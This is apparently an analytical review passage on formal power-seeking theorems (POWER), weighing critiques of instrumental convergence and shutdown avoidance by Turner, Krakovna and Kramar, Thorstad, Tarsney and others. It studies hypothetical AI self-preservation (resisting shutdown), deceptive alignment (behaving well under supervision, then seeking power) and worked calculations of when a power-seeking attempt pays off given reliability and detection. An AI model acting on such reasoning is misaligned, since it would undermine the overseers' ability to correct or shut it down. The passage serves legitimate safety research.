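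| Premise | What the POWER results contribute |
|---|---|
| The system pursues goals, so it picks actions for their expected results. | Nothing. The researcher assumes this by giving the agent an optimal policy. |
| Its goals resemble a draw from a broad distribution. | Nothing. The researcher chooses the distribution. |
| It plans far enough ahead for later options to matter. | They show how POWER changes with the planning horizon, but not what horizon a real system has. |
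| It has reliable control over outcomes. | They show how much control slips remove, but not how often a real system slips. |
| Gaining power is worth its cost. | They measure the benefit in a given environment. Apart from travel time, the researcher has to add the costs. |

### Does training produce an agent with a goal?

In an MDP, the reward function is the agent's goal by definition, but *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes reward in training as a tool that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes a network's parameters. A network can come to behave in ways that earned reward without ever trying to get more of it. Turner blamed confusion between these two roles of reward for the thousands of hours he had spent proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, he gave two of his own papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

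*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is narrower than its title suggests. It disputes the idea that a company could scale up a text-predicting network, adjust it lightly using human feedback, and end up with a system that secretly schemes against people. Turner explicitly excludes systems that developers train to be agentic and autonomous. When a commenter asked about very long training on tasks where reward depends on outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency with a broad scope, though it wasn't obvious to him that disaster would follow by default. Another commenter objected that developers had already moved beyond the kind of training he had in mind, by applying reinforcement learning to models' written reasoning. The more developers train systems this way, the less the essay's argument applies to them.

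Commenters also disagreed about AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves using a learned evaluation of positions. One argued that the search directly maximises reward, since a deep enough search would correct any errors in the evaluation. Turner replied that in practice the program relies on the learned evaluation, so it may be optimising something that was only correlated with reward in the past. This disagreement has limited bearing on instrumental convergence, because even a program that searched for ways to capture pieces would choose actions for their results and need to stay in the game. Turner still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, as opposed to the reward function its trainers used.

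Whether trained systems have such goals remains an open question. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of the arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so.

### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) replaced random goals with goals that training could have produced. They call a reward function *training-compatible* if the trained agent acts optimally for it in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are both compatible with that training. When researchers moved the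 coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any training-compatible goal for which shutting down is optimal.
2. Pick a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with the reward for shutdown. The agent met neither state during training, so the new goal is also training-compatible.
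3. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other reward repeatedly. If its visits to the other state add up to more than one after discounting, shutdown can have been optimal only because it had the higher reward. After the swap, the other state has the higher reward, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem, at least n ÷ (n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown.

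With nine such states, that is 90 per cent. The number of states that qualify depends on the planning horizon. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, its discounted visits there exceed one when γ is above about 0.82 if the state is ten steps away, or about 0.97 if it is a hundred steps away.

The published proof requires the agent to be certain of reaching the state and returning to it. An agent that sometimes slips in a connected region still meets this condition, but one with a lasting risk of an irreversible accident doesn't. The argument still holds under moderate noise, because the swap works whenever the expected discounted visits exceed one. For example, an agent that can step straight into a state and stay there, with a 1 per cent risk per step of falling into a pit, can expect about 50 discounted visits at γ = 0.99.

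Other assumptions matter more. Krakovna and Kramar list six: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones, the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't return to any state it knew from training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because allowing them can reverse the result. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can either shut down, which ends its rewards, or stay forever in one other state. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is better for 99.5 per cent of goals, because the agent keeps collecting reward. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, shutdown is better for 99.5 per cent, because every further step lowers the total. The models in earlier sections avoid this problem because their shutdown state gives its reward at every step, as other states do, so each option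 is best for half of all goals under either range. An agent that had learned to treat extra steps as undesirable would have a reason to finish its task and stop.

The agent must also never have experienced shutdown in training. If developers had rewarded it for accepting shutdown, its goal would have to fit those rewards, and a swap could produce a goal that doesn't.

### Is a learned goal a random draw?

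Krakovna and Kramar's most contested assumption is that training picks at random among the compatible goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, show the flaw in this kind of reasoning with the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of problems. Almost all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers to most other problems, so counting functions would lead one to expect the network to memorise the sample and fail everywhere else. Yet networks do learn to add, because training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data. It may favour some goals just as strongly.

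Belrose and Pope were criticizing an argument that AI systems will become schemers. Evan Hubinger, who defended the argument, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said he had been counting the parameter settings that produce each kind of system. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He imagines an agent that values being shut down above everything else. Most ways of reassigning its values among the possible outcomes would make it avoid shutdown, but this doesn't mean it could easily have ended up with those other values. He compares the agent to himself, since he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Each further crime he could commit against her, such as blackmail or murder, adds to the number of reassignments that favour crime without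 making him more likely to commit one.

Krakovna and Kramar's approach partly answers this. It lets training determine the agent's behaviour in familiar situations and applies the counting only to what training left open, which is where developers have least control. CoinRun shows that agents can learn an unintended goal that fits their training. But the agent learned to run to the place where the coin had always been, which is evidence against treating its goal as a random draw from the huge number that fitted. A count of goals is a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows nothing about what training favours, but even modest evidence about that should outweigh it.

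### Evidence from language models

Thorstad thinks that language models make extreme versions of misaligned goals less likely. The standard examples of trained agents going wrong involve much simpler systems. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. It also rejected hoarding keys, on the grounds that the game rewarded opening chests.

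These two informal exchanges show that one model could recognise a bad way of pursuing a goal, which the simpler agents presumably couldn't. The exchanges don't show what the model would do if it could act, and they didn't measure POWER or vary how reliably its actions worked. Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that people who expect superintelligent systems to lack either must argue for that view.

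*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals that led it to behave well. It would then seek power more openly once it noticed that training was over. If so, a reassuring answer from a system is weak evidence that it is aligned, because a misaligned system would give the same answer. But the argument assumes that the system already has misaligned goals, so it can't show that a given model has them.

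Watching a model act gives better evidence, but its behavior can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a language-model agent interferes with an attempt to switch it off during a task. It may have understood the task as taking priority over the shutdown notice. Training may have strengthened a habit of finishing tasks whatever gets in the way. It may be imitating stories about machines that resist being shut down. Or it may have worked out that it can't achieve its goal once it is off, the only one of these explanations that involves instrumental reasoning.

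The explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that reasons instrumentally should stop resisting shutdown when it has nothing left to do, and should resist less when its actions after the shutdown attempt are unlikely to work. Resistance that comes from habit or imitation might persist in both cases. If clearer instructions make the resistance disappear, confusion about priorities is the most likely cause.

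An experiment with one task tests only one goal, so it doesn't measure POWER, even if the model shows clear instrumental reasoning. The share of trials in which a model resists shutdown measures how often one system takes that action, while an optimality probability measures how many goals would make the action best.

### Which option counts as more powerful?

Suppose a system does have goals, but nobody knows what they are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were selected at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's present desires, and keeping options open. Gaining power over others isn't among them. Following Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humanity could even close off options, because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

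Gallow's findings are closer to the POWER results than they first appear. If slips can occur only when the agent chooses its final state, an agent with nine final states to choose from and a slip probability of 0.4 has a POWER of 0.74 in the long-horizon limit. Cutting the slip probability to 0.1 raises this to 0.86, while keeping it at 0.4 and giving the agent 99 final states raises POWER only to 0.794. An agent that already has several good options can therefore gain more from reducing the role of chance than from acquiring many more options. It might do this by taking control away from people who could interfere, or by checking its own work.

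The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. POWER can't help settle this, because in the standard definition the agent's reward function never changes once it is assigned.

Tarsney accepts that power is useful for most goals but doubts that this fact predicts much. He replaces the MDP with a decision tree, in which the agent makes a finite number of choices, some steps are random, and only the final outcome matters. He shows that several notions of power are convergent instrumental goals in this setting, but proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. In many situations, predicting which option an agent would prefer requires knowing something about its goals.

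POWER avoids such gaps only because the researcher chooses a reward distribution. In the earlier comparison under uniform rewards, a branch with three final states and a slip probability of 0.2 gave a far-sighted agent slightly more POWER than a branch with two final states and no slips. If each state is instead worth either 1 or 0, the ranking depends on how common the 1s are. When one state in ten is worth 1 on average, the three-state branch still leads, by 0.237 to 0.190. When nine in ten are, the two-state branch leads, by 0.990 to 0.979, because an agent that values most states gains little from a third option and loses more from slips. None of these distributions favours any particular state, so assuming that the agent is equally likely to prefer any outcome isn't enough to rank the branches.

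Tarsney's exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it wants, at no cost, is at least as good as every alternative for every possible goal, so the ranking no longer depends on the distribution of goals. Convergence is therefore most predictive in the scenario that people worry about most. The theorem doesn't show whether an AI system will ever have such an opportunity.

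Thorstad also questions the ranking. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states (such as counting different sheep) that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 95 states and the rest of the world has five where the agent could settle, the best final state is in Dreamland for 95 per cent of goals, and most far-sighted agents should go there. Thorstad argues that either developers can remove the danger by offering their systems a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

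The best reply is to accept that a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland as one outcome, and to count only differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals. If the five states outside Dreamland still differ in ways that matter, five of the six outcomes are again outside it. This restores the tendency to avoid shutdown, but it requires a judgement about what agents care about, and the theorems were supposed to hold without that information.

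### Is power worth the price?

Thorstad's most general objection is that the argument for existential risk works only if a wide range of agents would seek not just power, but so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

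Turner and colleagues come closest to the stronger claim when they conjecture that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems concern options and shutdown, and Thorstad notes that an agent trying to help humanity would also want to be in a good position to do so. The two-agent gridworlds offer some support for the conjecture, but there, too, the researchers gave the agents unrelated goals.

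Defenders of the risk argument can reply that it holds even if most agents wouldn't behave catastrophically. On Tarsney's account, it requires only that developers can't be extremely confident, before deployment, that they have trained a default tendency out of a system. Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default. But he also allows that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard if people actively try, which no one did when humans evolved. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof, since Thorstad wants a strong argument that the danger is likely and his opponents want strong evidence that it isn't.

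POWER can at least show how the size of the incentive depends on the chance of success and any penalty for trying. Suppose a far-sighted agent can choose between two final states, which is worth 2/3 when averaged over goals. It could try to gain access to nine, which would be worth 0.9, but if it fails, someone shuts it down, which is worth 1/2. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.4p on average, which is more than 2/3 when p is above about 42 per cent. If the attempt also brings a lasting penalty of 0.1 per step, such as harm to something else the agent values, p must be above 67 per cent. With a penalty of 0.2, p must be above 92 per cent, and with a penalty above about 0.23, even certain success isn't worth it.

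These are averages over goals, and an agent that knows its own goal may have much less to gain. If one of its present options already gives it 0.95, the attempt can raise that by at most 0.05 and could lower it by 0.45. The attempt would need more than a 90 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, even if the wider choice were sure to include a perfect outcome.

When a plan has many steps, its chance of success depends heavily on reliability. The table assumes that the attempt takes 50 steps, any error leads to shutdown, and there are no other downsides.

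| Success rate per step | Chance that the whole plan works | Average value of the attempt | Average value of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.531 | 0.667 |
| 98% | 36% | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.880 | 0.667 |

The attempt becomes worthwhile once each step succeeds about 98.3 per cent of the time. Below that rate, an agent could have the goals described in the risk argument and still be better off not trying to change its situation. Good behaviour from an unreliable system is therefore weak evidence about its goals, because a later version with the same goals and fewer errors could have good reason to act differently.

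Reliability also matters after the attempt. If slips affect the final choice equally whether the agent has two options or nine, having nine is worth 0.233 × (1 − ε) more than having two. With a lasting penalty of 0.2, gaining access to all nine is worthwhile only when ε is below about 0.14, even if the attempt is certain to succeed.

The values in the 50-step table apply only if errors cannot be undone. If the agent can instead retry a failed step on the next turn, a system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time finishes the plan in about 53 steps on average. For a sufficiently far-sighted agent, this delay barely lowers the plan's value, so the attempt would be worth nearly 0.9. The incentive therefore depends on how often the agent's actions fail and on whether people detect a failed attempt and respond before the agent can try again.
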